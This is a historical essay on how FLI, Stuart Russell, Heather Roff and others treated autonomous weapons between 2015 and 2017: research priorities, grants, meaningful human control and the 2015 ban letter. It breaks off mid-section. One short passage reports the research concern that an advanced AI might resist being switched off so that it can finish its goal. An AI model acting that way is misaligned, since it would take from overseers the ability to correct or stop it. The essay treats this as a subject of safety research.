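# Advocacy and Research on Autonomous Weapons in the AI Safety Community, 2015–2017

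## Autonomous weapons and the AI safety community before 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit in the Boston area, published an open letter supporting research on robust and beneficial artificial intelligence, with a list of research questions. In July it released a second letter, in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Largely the same people and funders supported both letters, but the January letter led mainly to research grants, while the July letter led to a film and years of treaty lobbying.

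It is not obvious why FLI treated one danger from AI as a research problem and another as a matter for governments. It did not separate the two completely, since the January list included questions about weapons and at least one of the grants paid for work on them. A handful of academics had called for a ban in 2009, before FLI existed, and diplomats in Geneva had already spent a week discussing the subject by the time FLI held its launch event in May 2014.

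### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Many definitions of autonomous weapons resemble one that the US Department of Defense adopted in November 2012. Its Directive 3000.09 covers any system that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported shortly afterwards. When the department revised the directive in 2023, it changed this wording only by removing "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. States had not agreed on a common definition by 2014, and the difficulty of applying the directive's wording to actual machines helps explain why.

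A remotely piloted drone does not count as an autonomous weapon. The aircraft may hold its own course and the missile may steer itself, but a pilot watching video at a console chooses the target and fires.

A missile-defence system in automatic mode falls within this definition. The crew of a ship or base switches the system on, its radar detects incoming missiles, and its computer selects which to shoot at and when, because nobody could approve each shot in the seconds available. An operator watches and can stop it. The 2023 directive expressly counts such "operator-supervised" systems as autonomous, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and at least 30 countries had defences of this kind by 2015. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and perhaps the best-known scientific advocate of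 a ban, excludes them from his case for one. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) calls them autonomous but not lethal, since they shoot at missiles, not people.

Russell worries about an armed quadcopter that searches for people. It carries a camera, a few grams of explosive and software that compares what the camera sees with a description, such as a man with a rifle or one particular face. It can do this without being conscious or hating anyone. Whoever launches it chooses the area and the description, but does not know exactly whom it will kill, or when. Russell compares this with a chess program. The programmer starts the program but does not choose its moves, which depend on positions nobody has seen before.

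A ban has to cover quadcopters but exempt missile defence systems, although both are autonomous.

### Accident and misuse

The quadcopter can do harm in two quite different ways. Suppose an army sends it out to find armed men, and a child is playing in the street with a toy gun. The software takes the toy for a rifle and the quadcopter kills the child. This is accident risk, the risk that an AI system does harm its designers and users did not intend. Suppose instead that the software never errs, and someone launches a swarm of these machines with orders to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city. Everything works. This is misuse risk, the risk that people use an AI system that works as intended to do harm. (Russell gives both examples, and credits the toy gun to the campaigners at Human Rights Watch.)

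The two cases need different remedies. Better image recognition would save the child, but it would also make the massacre more thorough. Preventing the massacre requires keeping the swarm out of the attacker's hands or finding a defence against it.

"Misuse" is an odd word for a weapon, since weapons are meant to harm. The line between misuse and accident is also sometimes unclear. A commander who sends an error-prone quadcopter into a crowded market does not intend to kill the shoppers, but can hardly call their deaths an accident. Critics of autonomous weapons warn of an "accountability gap", meaning that nobody would be held responsible for a killing when a machine selected the target. Defenders reply, according to Russell, that the law already covers the people who launch such an attack, through criminal intent or criminal negligence.

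### The safety community and the founding of FLI

The AI safety community, meaning the researchers, institutes and funders who worked on risks from advanced AI, was small in 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did technical research on what it called Friendly AI, meaning AI that is more capable than humans but has goals that are good for them. Its mid-2014 strategic plan left public outreach and strategic research to others. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studied AI as one of several existential risks, which are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Open Philanthropy, which later became a large funder of the field, was still a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and was deciding which causes to support.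 None of these organisations had made autonomous weapons its main subject.

FLI joined them in May 2014. Its five founders were the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna, and the Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, who had also helped to found CSER. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes its broad mission to support "research and initiatives for safeguarding life". In practice the founders leaned towards outreach. Volunteers ran the institute, and its advantage over its sister organisations was that they could talk to researchers at Harvard and MIT in person. One of its first plans was to bring AI researchers together to write safety guidelines. Russell sat on its advisory board, with the geneticist George Church and Stephen Hawking.

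The actor Alan Alda chaired FLI's launch event, a panel discussion at MIT on 24 May. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists the physicist Frank Wilczek as speaking on "near-term AI and autonomous weapons" and Tallinn on "long-term AI and singularity scenarios". The programme of a single evening is limited evidence, but FLI had autonomous weapons on its agenda from the first day and already listed them separately from the risks that MIRI worked on.

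### The campaign, 2009–2014

The campaign against autonomous weapons began among academics with concerns other than AI safety. In September 2009, Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow met for two days in Sheffield and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Between them, they worked in robotics, physics, bioethics and philosophy. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called on governments to begin discussing arms control for military robots. It proposed a prohibition on armed autonomous unmanned systems on the ground that machines should not make the decision to kill people. It also called on states to consider whether such systems would lower the threshold of armed conflict, which they could do even if they worked as intended.

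A year later, a workshop in Berlin produced a longer text, which a majority of the participants endorsed. One of its proposals was to restrict armed uninhabited systems below a minimum size, years before Russell and others took up the danger of very small weapons. Two of the signatories, Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, had written a book together on machine ethics, which was about the closest connection between the early campaign and the safety community.

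Autonomous weapons gained wider public attention in November 2012. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The report argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for what the weapons did. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive aimed to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", and listed software errors,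 malfunctions and enemy cyber attacks among the causes. It allowed human-supervised systems to choose targets when defending bases and vehicles under sudden attack, as long as the targets were not people.

Both the campaigners and the Pentagon were often discussing accidents at this point. The campaigners concluded that nobody should have autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon concluded that armed forces should test them properly.

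In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator and ICRAC as a co-founder. In May Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, submitted a report to the Human Rights Council that called for national moratoria. The UN's disarmament chief at the time later recalled, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, that she met Heyns soon afterwards and brought his report to member states' attention. That November 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. After the meeting, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the first part of the founders' request, for a discussion, had been met. He posted this on 18 May, six days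 before FLI's launch event.

The phrase from the May meeting that remained in use was "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, first used it in a 2013 report on British policy. It means that a person must have real and informed control over each use of force. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposes three conditions for such control: the operator makes a conscious, informed decision to use the weapon; the operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful; and the designers have tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained the operator, well enough for the control to be effective.

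Horowitz and Scharre count a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the pilot cannot see the target and relies entirely on sensors and computers. They also found that supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" disagreed about what it adds. Some took it as a guide to obeying the existing laws of war, others as a new rule that would make a weapon illegal even if it obeyed all the old ones. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without an agreed definition, the phrase could become a platitude. One concern behind it was that an autonomous weapon that fails may attack many wrong targets before anyone can stop it. Safety researchers had a similar concern about AI in general, and were asking how people could keep control of a system after switching it on.

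### The CCW and its consensus rule

The states met in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention's main text sets out the procedure, and its protocols each restrict one kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiary weapons. Any state party can propose a new protocol, which the parties then negotiate. Once they adopt it, it binds only the states that separately accept it.

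The protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties adopted in Vienna in October 1995, was the encouraging precedent for people who wanted to ban a weapon in advance. Several countries had worked on lasers that would permanently blind enemy soldiers, and states outlawed them before they became a normal part of war. The protocol bans the use and transfer only of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It exempts incidental blinding by lawful military lasers, such as rangefinders, and leaves it mostly to other rules.

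The precedent of the blinding laser ban may apply only partly to autonomous weapons. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep all their other lasers. But much of the technology that lets a quadcopter hunt people, including its camera, navigation and recognition software, is also used in civilian products and in weapons that armies do not intend to give up. An inspector can see what a blinding laser is for, but whether a person approves each shot is harder to check because it depends largely on software and orders.

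The parties also decide by consensus, so a single country can block what many others support, as the Turkish outlet Anews explained in its coverage of the 2026 review conference. This gives the countries best able to build autonomous weapons a veto over any ban on them. The rule can still be defended, because a protocol adopted this way has at least been accepted by the states with large armies, and a ban without them might achieve little. Russell points to two ways around such a body. The UN General Assembly, which can act by majority, adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 after it had stalled in another forum that required consensus, and the campaign against landmines got its treaty outside the UN.

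### How Stuart Russell came to the subject

Russell came to autonomous weapons through Human Rights Watch rather than FLI or MIRI. By his own account, the organisation emailed him in February 2013 to ask him to support its new campaign. He belonged to its Northern California committee and had worked for more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, so he was familiar with arms control, though not with autonomous weapons. The email puzzled him at first. He then suggested that computer scientists might first adopt a professional code with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans," which he thought any normal person would agree with.

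His other accounts are less precise but broadly consistent. In Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he dates the email to "around 2013", and he told a UK parliamentary committee that he had been in the discussions "since around 2014", when the discussions between states began. The written account has one error in its chronology. It presents Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* as a response to the 2013 UN report, but *Losing Humanity* came out about six months before Heyns submitted that report.

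The slip has little effect on the dating of his own part. In the surrounding passage, he disagrees with the people who recruited him. Over the years he came to regard the emphasis on accidental targeting, including the toy gun example, as a strategic mistake. It kept both sides arguing about how accurately the weapons could tell a soldier from a civilian, when in his view the larger danger was what they would do to warfare and the balance of power if they worked. When the CCW invited him to Geneva as an AI expert in 2015, he went intending to appeal to states' self-interest.

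## January 2015: autonomous weapons in the research priorities and the grants

A few months before he went to Geneva, Russell helped write a list of research questions about AI, several of which concerned autonomous weapons. The list grew out of "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. It lasted three days and had 79 participants, and Jaan Tallinn paid for all of it, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI counted three big results: an open letter, the list of questions, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

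The January 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is four paragraphs long and does not mention weapons. Its signatories observe that AI researchers have mostly worked on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

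This describes fairly well what it takes to avoid accidents, but not misuse, where the system already does what its owner wants. The word "beneficial" presumably rules out misuse, because the letter is about benefits to society as a whole. But it leaves open whose wishes count when people want opposite things, as in a war.

The letter might have attracted fewer signatures if it had settled this question. About 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year. They ranged from the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, to MIRI's researchers and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Musk said he gave the money because so many leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important.

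### Weapons in the research-priorities document

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published the list of questions in *AI Magazine* the following winter, under the same title as the letter. Daniel Dewey was then at the Future of Humanity Institute. FLI had circulated the list since January, so some of the wording may have changed before it was printed. Autonomous weapons were included early, though. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control*, posted soon after FLI announced its grants in summer 2015, already named autonomous weapons and human control over them as January priorities.

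The document divides research into short-term and long-term priorities and mentions weapons only among the short-term ones. Weapons have their own entry under "Law and Ethics Research", alongside entries on liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, privacy and professional ethics. The entry is one paragraph, made up entirely of questions.

Several of these questions are legal. Can autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and others in war? Can anyone define autonomy precisely enough to ban such weapons? If the weapons are lawful, how should armed forces fit them into the chain of command so that particular people stay responsible for what the weapons do? What does "meaningful human control" over a weapon mean? Lawyers could not answer all of these questions alone, because whether a weapon can comply with humanitarian law depends partly on whether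 its software can tell a soldier from a civilian, and engineers would have to test that.

Other questions are empirical. Russell and his co-authors ask whether states could enforce a ban, whether the weapons would make political leaders less reluctant to fight, and whether they might cause battles or wars by accident. They also ask if such weapons would become "the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists", a question about misuse. A political scientist could study this, for example by looking at who adopted earlier cheap weapons, but Russell and his co-authors suggest no method. They end the entry by asking how to encourage transparency and public discussion.

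Russell and colleagues discuss the technical question elsewhere in the document, under the heading "Control". They write that people may want to keep meaningful human control over some safety-critical systems, "especially vehicles and weapons platforms". A person could be "in the loop", approving each shot, or "on the loop", watching and able to step in. Either way, they say, making sure the control is real will take technical work. They then recommend automated cars as a test-bed for passing control between person and machine, and do not return to weapons in the passage.

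The document draws on the campaign. It cites Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* for the idea of a ban, a paper by ICRAC co-founder Peter Asaro for the danger of accidental wars, and two works by Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, for meaningful human control. Roff is also among those thanked for comments.

However, the document does not endorse a ban. It includes questions about what would follow if states banned the weapons and what would follow if they allowed them. FLI had published the open letter calling for a ban by the end of July, while most of the research projects it had chosen to fund were due to start by September. So FLI took its position before anyone had used its money to find out whether states could define or enforce a ban. People can support a ban on principle without knowing this, as Russell and others evidently did.

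### Verification, validity, security and control

The computer-science part of the document first cites autonomous weapons, along with vehicles and trading systems, as a reason for the growing interest in systems with strong guarantees. It then sorts the ways an AI system can fail under four headings. The armed quadcopter can illustrate each, although the document does not use that example.

Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For the quadcopter, φ might include that its satellite positioning works, and ψ might be that it never fires outside a marked area. Programmers had already verified some ordinary software, such as seL4, the core of an operating system. The document also mentions HACMS, a programme of the US military research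 agency DARPA.

Learning systems are harder to verify because the designer knows only part of the environment and the behaviour depends on the training data. Learning theory offers a weaker guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases. Such guarantees mostly assume that the new cases come independently from the same source as the training examples, an assumption that an enemy could break in a war by changing uniforms. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantees require an impractically large number of examples.

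Validity is about whether the requirements were the right ones. A system with a flawless proof can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ leaves out something people care about. The document's example is a robot vacuum instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. A quadcopter instructed to attack anyone holding a rifle might attack a soldier who is holding his up to surrender.

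Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system, such as an enemy who takes over the quadcopter's radio link and sends the aircraft back to its own base. Control means that people can still correct the system once it is running. The paper puts this as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

A dictator who sends quadcopters to kill his opponents could meet all four standards, at least as he would understand them. His engineers have verified the software, it does what he wants, nobody can hack it, and he can call it back. Progress on all four would give him a more reliable weapon. Validity can fairly be read to cover harmful consequences too, and Russell and colleagues do say that deciding what counts as good behaviour is an ethical question for each field of use. But no advance in validity research would oblige the dictator to accept an ethicist's answer.

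For one form of misuse, cyberattack, the safety community did have a technical agenda in 2015, at least on paper. Under "Security", *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* says that attackers will probably use AI and machine learning themselves, and that attacks between states and private actors could become a source of harm. It proposes research on using machine learning to detect intrusions, analyse malicious software and find flaws in other programs. Its long-term half tentatively suggests that the contest between attackers and defenders favours defenders, which may be a reason to pursue research on defence "wholeheartedly". The document proposes no similar research on defending a city against a swarm of quadcopters.

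The paper's long-term half repeats the four headings for machines that would outperform people at most cognitive tasks. It also uses "meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 had introduced for weapons only two years earlier, for the problem of controlling a system that might itself resist control. The paper raises the concern that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task if it is off, and recommends research on systems without this tendency.

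### Where the money went

Musk's $10 million was to pay for a research programme based on these priorities. FLI invited proposals early in 2015, and about 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. The first round was to distribute about $6 million. Musk's money came at $2 million a year for three years, which made it awkward to fund short projects without leaving some of the later money unspent.

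Open Philanthropy made risks from AI a priority cause in March 2015 and followed the selection closely. Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, reviewed first-round applications. Open Philanthropy concluded that the $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded, and added $1,186,000. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimated that about eight of the 37 successful projects had been below the cut-off before it added this money. Dewey helped FLI run the competition and afterwards joined Open Philanthropy to manage its work on AI.

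FLI announced the 37 projects on 1 July in *$11M AI safety research program launched* and put the total at about $7 million. Its annual report gives a total of $7.1 million, but the individual awards in that report add up to $6,704,830. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The shares below use the sum of the individual awards, though the differences hardly affect the proportions.

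One of the 37 projects was about autonomous weapons. Going by the published summaries, three others had some connection with weapons or with people who mean harm.

| Lead researcher | Award | Share of total | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heather Roff, University of Denver | $136,918 | 2.0% | Human control over autonomous weapons |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | 2.7% | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines, with weapons as one example |
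| Benjamin Rubinstein, University of Melbourne | $98,532 | 1.5% | Software to test how attackers could exploit learning systems |
| Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford | $1,500,000 | 22.4% | AI policy centre, with "bad actors" as one of two sources of danger |

On the narrowest count, weapons received about 2% of the money, or just under 5% with Wallach's workshops included. All four awards together come to almost 29%, but that overstates the share for weapons because most of it went to Bostrom's centre to study policy for AI systems that exceed human abilities. The centre's summary mentions irresponsible governments only briefly. Rubinstein's project was about attacks on AI systems, not attacks using AI. None of the summaries proposes research on AI-aided cyberattack, although the research-priorities document had mentioned it.

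Some grants went to related projects that focused on other uses of AI. ICRAC's Asaro received $116,974 to study who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. The examples in his summary are shopping assistants and self-driving cars. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan was to look for weaknesses in financial markets that trading algorithms could exploit, mainly out of concern for the markets' stability. Michael Wooldridge at Oxford received $125,000 to begin a code of ethics for AI research, much as Russell had suggested to Human Rights Watch in 2013, but Wooldridge's project was to cover medicine, autonomous vehicles and automated trading, not weapons.

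Most of the remaining projects were about accidents, in which a system does something its designers did not intend. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, for example, was to develop algorithms that detect unforeseen situations and request human help. Russell received the largest award to a single project, $342,727, for research on how AI systems can learn what people want by observing them. This was two and a half times what FLI gave Roff for work on weapons.

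Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000 for a project whose summary also uses the phrase "meaningful human control". He argued that such control becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable, and proposed a compromise in which the system does what a human operator would have done if asked. This may be reasonable for an office assistant, but a weapon built this way would fire whenever its software predicted that the commander would have approved, which is close to what the campaigners wanted to forbid.

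It is hard to tell how far the 2% reflects FLI's priorities. The share is small because only one funded project was about weapons; Roff's award was close to the average of about $145,000 for projects other than Bostrom's centre. The panel may have rejected other weapons projects, or hardly anyone may have applied. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals.

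Open Philanthropy welcomed the breadth of the programme and mentioned the control of autonomous weapons as part of it. But the directions it called most promising, with low confidence, were transparency, robustness to changes of context, calibrated uncertainty, general forecasting and similar topics. In its 2017 review, it counted six projects on policy and strategy and thought it probably would not have wanted to fund any of them directly. The review does not name them, but Roff's project was probably one, since its main purpose was policy.

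### Roff and Moyes on human control

Roff carried out her project with Article 36 and its head, Richard Moyes. The plan was to work out what "meaningful human control" should mean, build a public dataset of weapons that already had some autonomous functions, and bring the results to the diplomats in Geneva.

Their main paper on the concept was a briefing for delegates to the CCW meeting of April 2016. Its opening page, reproduced in Roff and Moyes's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, bases the requirement on two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

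The first premise alone would rule out very little, because few governments say they want machines with no human control whatsoever. The second, about the button, also rules out a weapon whose crew approves every shot but knows only the instructions on a screen, because on this view having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control.

Roff and Moyes then listed the requirements for control, which Kumar (2016) reported for FLI in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its users should have accurate information. People should be able to act and intervene in time, and humans should have control during attacks. The list overlaps with the three conditions that Horowitz and Scharre had proposed a year earlier, but Roff and Moyes put more weight on what happens after launch, while Horowitz and Scharre placed much of the control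 in the decision to use the weapon.

In *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons*, an FLI interview in HuffPost, Roff called the idea of a human in the loop "a really unhelpful heuristic". She cited what the British Ministry of Defence calls the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody is going to walk into a hangar and find that the aircraft has decided to go to war. People will always decide to use these weapons, so asking whether a person is involved somewhere helps little. Roff would instead ask how large a task the commander hands over, how much the commander knows at that point, and how much time and distance separate the decision from the use of force. The longer the gap, the more the situation on the ground can change.

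Roff's legal argument follows from this. The law of war requires a commander to take precautions in each attack and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, a test called proportionality. If the commander launches a weapon that goes from one attack to the next without checking back, the weapon in effect judges proportionality in the commander's place. Roff holds that humanitarian law prohibits this and that it is also morally wrong, because no one can hand a moral obligation to something that is not a moral agent.

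How much the requirement excludes depends largely on what counts as one attack. If a commander may describe a three-day search of a whole province as a single attack, she can fulfil her duty once, at the start, and the requirement excludes almost nothing. If each shot is a separate attack, it excludes most missile-defence systems in automatic mode, which hardly anyone wants to ban. Asaro, who took part in the same interview, saw the problem in weapons that operate over many miles and days and choose targets on their own. He said part of the task was to work out exactly what counts as a targeting decision.

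Asaro also described a change in the UN discussions that bears on the January question about definitions. The participants were turning to the decisions to select a target and fire in individual attacks, rather than trying to define an autonomous system. This avoids having to distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones, which Roff thought the Pentagon's definition had failed to do. She complained that it was unclear whether "select" in that definition meant anything more than "detect". However, the new approach requires someone to decide how much human control is enough.

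### The dataset of existing weapons

Roff built the dataset because participants in three years of CCW meetings had usually mentioned only two or three weapons, which gave the impression that there was nothing else to worry about. Their examples included the Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air and dives at radar transmitters, and an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross had also asked for more data on the weapons that states already used.

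She began with the five largest arms-exporting countries, which were the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. She identified each country's largest arms manufacturers from a ranking by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, then collected public information on the systems they made that were in service. The project's slides put the number of systems at 256, while Kumar's profile of September 2016 puts it at 284.

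This was a sensible way to get beyond two or three familiar examples, but the dataset omits secret systems and weapons from other exporters. It excludes the Harpy, for example, because Israel is not one of the five countries.

Roff scored each system on about 20 variables. Most of them record only whether the system has a certain ability, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. She then combined the main variables into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1.0:

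- Self-mobility covers moving, navigating, homing in on a target and staying in an area.
- Self-direction covers finding, recognising and ranking targets.
- Self-determination covers the decision to attack, automatic sharing of information, setting goals and planning, changing its own goals, and learning.

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. Roff concluded that autonomy is a matter of degree, so it makes little sense to ask only whether a weapon is autonomous. She also saw a trend towards better target recognition, communication and learning. Armed forces were giving their weapons more tasks and defining them more vaguely, so newer systems would need more self-determination.

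A weapon can score low on self-determination and still choose and attack targets on its own, because the decision to attack is only one of five abilities in that index. With equal weights, a simple weapon that can do this but cannot plan, learn, share information or change its goals would score just 0.2. It would still be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, and it is roughly what Russell was worried about. The indices are useful for comparing weapons and following trends, as Roff and Moyes intended, but less useful for deciding which weapons a ban should cover.

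### What the project fed into

Roff and Moyes used most of their results in diplomacy, as the grant proposal had promised. In March 2016 they both addressed a Red Cross expert meeting, and in April they spoke at the CCW meeting for which they had written the briefing. Roff presented to a weapons-review forum at the British Ministry of Defence in October. In December both spoke at an event that Canada hosted alongside the CCW's review conference. Moyes also wrote policy papers on British policy and on the legal review of new weapons, and Roff prepared several academic papers and wrote for *Slate* and *Wired*.

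So even the one grant for research on weapons went largely to support the treaty talks. The project was still research, since its dataset and analysis of control addressed the questions about definitions and law in the January document. But it did not set out to build or test a way of keeping an operator in control of a weapon, which the "Control" passage had described as technical work, and none of the other 36 summaries mentions doing this for weapons.

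In the FLI interview, Roff asked AI researchers to say publicly which abilities they would trust to work reliably and predictably on a weapon, and which they thought could not meet that standard.

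## July 2015: the open letter calling for a ban

By then, thousands of AI researchers had signed a much simpler public statement, the July 2015 letter. The letter was Russell's idea, according to an NPR report carried by GBH (2015). In April, at the second CCW meeting in Geneva, he had told diplomats that AI researchers were beginning to see autonomous weapons as a danger to their field's reputation, and that several professional associations were moving towards votes on the subject, as Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch recalled in Communications of the ACM.

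FLI coordinated the letter, published it on its website and checked the signatures. Roff helped draft it, according to Article 36's *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned*. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, handled the press, and Tegmark handled administration. Walsh's press release, which Robohub (2015) hosts, was under embargo until 27 July. Walsh and Russell announced the letter on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires.

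Published counts of the signatures range from 1,000 to more than 34,000, because people kept signing and some counts cover only researchers. On 27 July, Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015) put the figure at over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers and nearly 1,000 other people. Two days later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others. Within about a week of the letter's release, the total had passed 17,000, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). An undated count from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, so about 15% of the signatories were AI or robotics researchers. FLI's page showed 34,378 signatures in May 2026.

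Even the lowest of these counts was several times the roughly 270 experts who had signed a similar statement for ICRAC in October 2013. In Motherboard's *Thousands of scientists say we need a global ban on autonomous weapons*, Tegmark said that people had argued about the weapons for years, and that now the experts building the technology were speaking up. He counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed, as did the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal.

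The safety community signed too. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price and its advisers Hawking, Musk and Russell. But the letter also appealed to people who did not share that community's main concern. LeCun and Bengio had told the writer of Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* that they considered warnings about an AI catastrophe largely irrelevant and bad for the field. (LeCun had signed January's letter as well, so this had not kept him from supporting safety research.)

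### The argument of the letter

The text is only 437 words long. Its definition of autonomous weapons is almost the same as the Pentagon's, and its example is the armed quadcopter. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) runs roughly as follows:

1. It will be practically feasible to deploy autonomous weapons within years, not decades.
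2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. The weapons need no costly or rare materials, so they will become cheap, all significant military powers will mass-produce them, and they will reach terrorists, dictators and warlords.
4. Most AI researchers do not want to build them, and do not want others to provoke a public backlash against AI by doing so.
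5. International agreements have successfully prohibited other kinds of weapon, with the support of scientists.
6. States should therefore ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

The argument is almost entirely about misuse. The signatories warn of assassinations, of dictators controlling their people and of warlords killing an ethnic group. They do not mention accidents, such as the one involving the child with the toy gun. They give one sentence to the older dispute over whether robots would save soldiers' lives or make it easier to go to war, then set it aside because they see the "key question" as whether to start an arms race.

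The fifth premise does not fully support the conclusion. Past bans are a reason to try another only if states could also enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and the signatories do not explain how states would do that.

### From questions to assertions

In January, Russell and colleagues had asked which "technical realities and forecasts" should inform the law on autonomous weapons. The first premise of the July letter is such a forecast. The letter contains no evidence for it, but Russell offered some to NPR. He said South Korea had sentry robots in the demilitarised zone that could track a person two miles away and kill them with a rifle. A human normally had to approve the shot, "but if you flip the switch, it's in automatic mode". Horowitz and Scharre, who had not joined the call for a ban, also thought that some autonomous weapons were already technically possible. They said so in a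 *New York Times* op-ed, which CNAS (2015), their think tank, excerpted in May.

This is decent evidence for a stationary gun that monitors a strip of land where nobody is supposed to be. It is weaker evidence for the letter's own example, a quadcopter that searches a city for particular people, because the quadcopter has to fly between buildings and tell a rifle from an umbrella.

The weapons entry in the January list, at least in its printed form, covers how the weapons might lead to wars but not the second premise, that they would set off an arms race. FLI had therefore not asked researchers to study what the signatories, six months later, called the key question for humanity.

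The change is clearest in the third premise. Whether oppressors and terrorists would favour the weapons was an open question in January, but by July it was "only a matter of time" before such people had them. This is a prediction, supported by an argument from price and an analogy with the Kalashnikov rifle. Russell told Business Insider in *Here's the real reason researchers issued a dire warning about weapons* that warlords and guerrillas use Kalashnikovs to terrorise populations and governments use them to oppress their own people. Roff added that people could make crude copies of autonomous weapons cheaply and smuggle them easily. The analogy seems reasonable for cheap hardware and may even understate the problem, since software costs almost nothing to copy.

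The open letter mostly does not address the questions raised in January about how to define and enforce a ban. It uses the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it. Roff was only beginning to work out a definition with her FLI grant. She told *Popular Science*, "we all like the way it sounds, but what does it mean?"

The letter left questions about definition and enforcement unanswered, and critics raised them within days. Diplomats could have settled the wording later, since the letter was not a draft treaty.

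### What AI researchers wanted

The fourth premise is a factual claim about AI researchers, and in 2015 the main evidence for it was the letter's signatures. Nearly 3,000 researchers signed, which is a large number, but people who wanted to build such weapons would not have signed.

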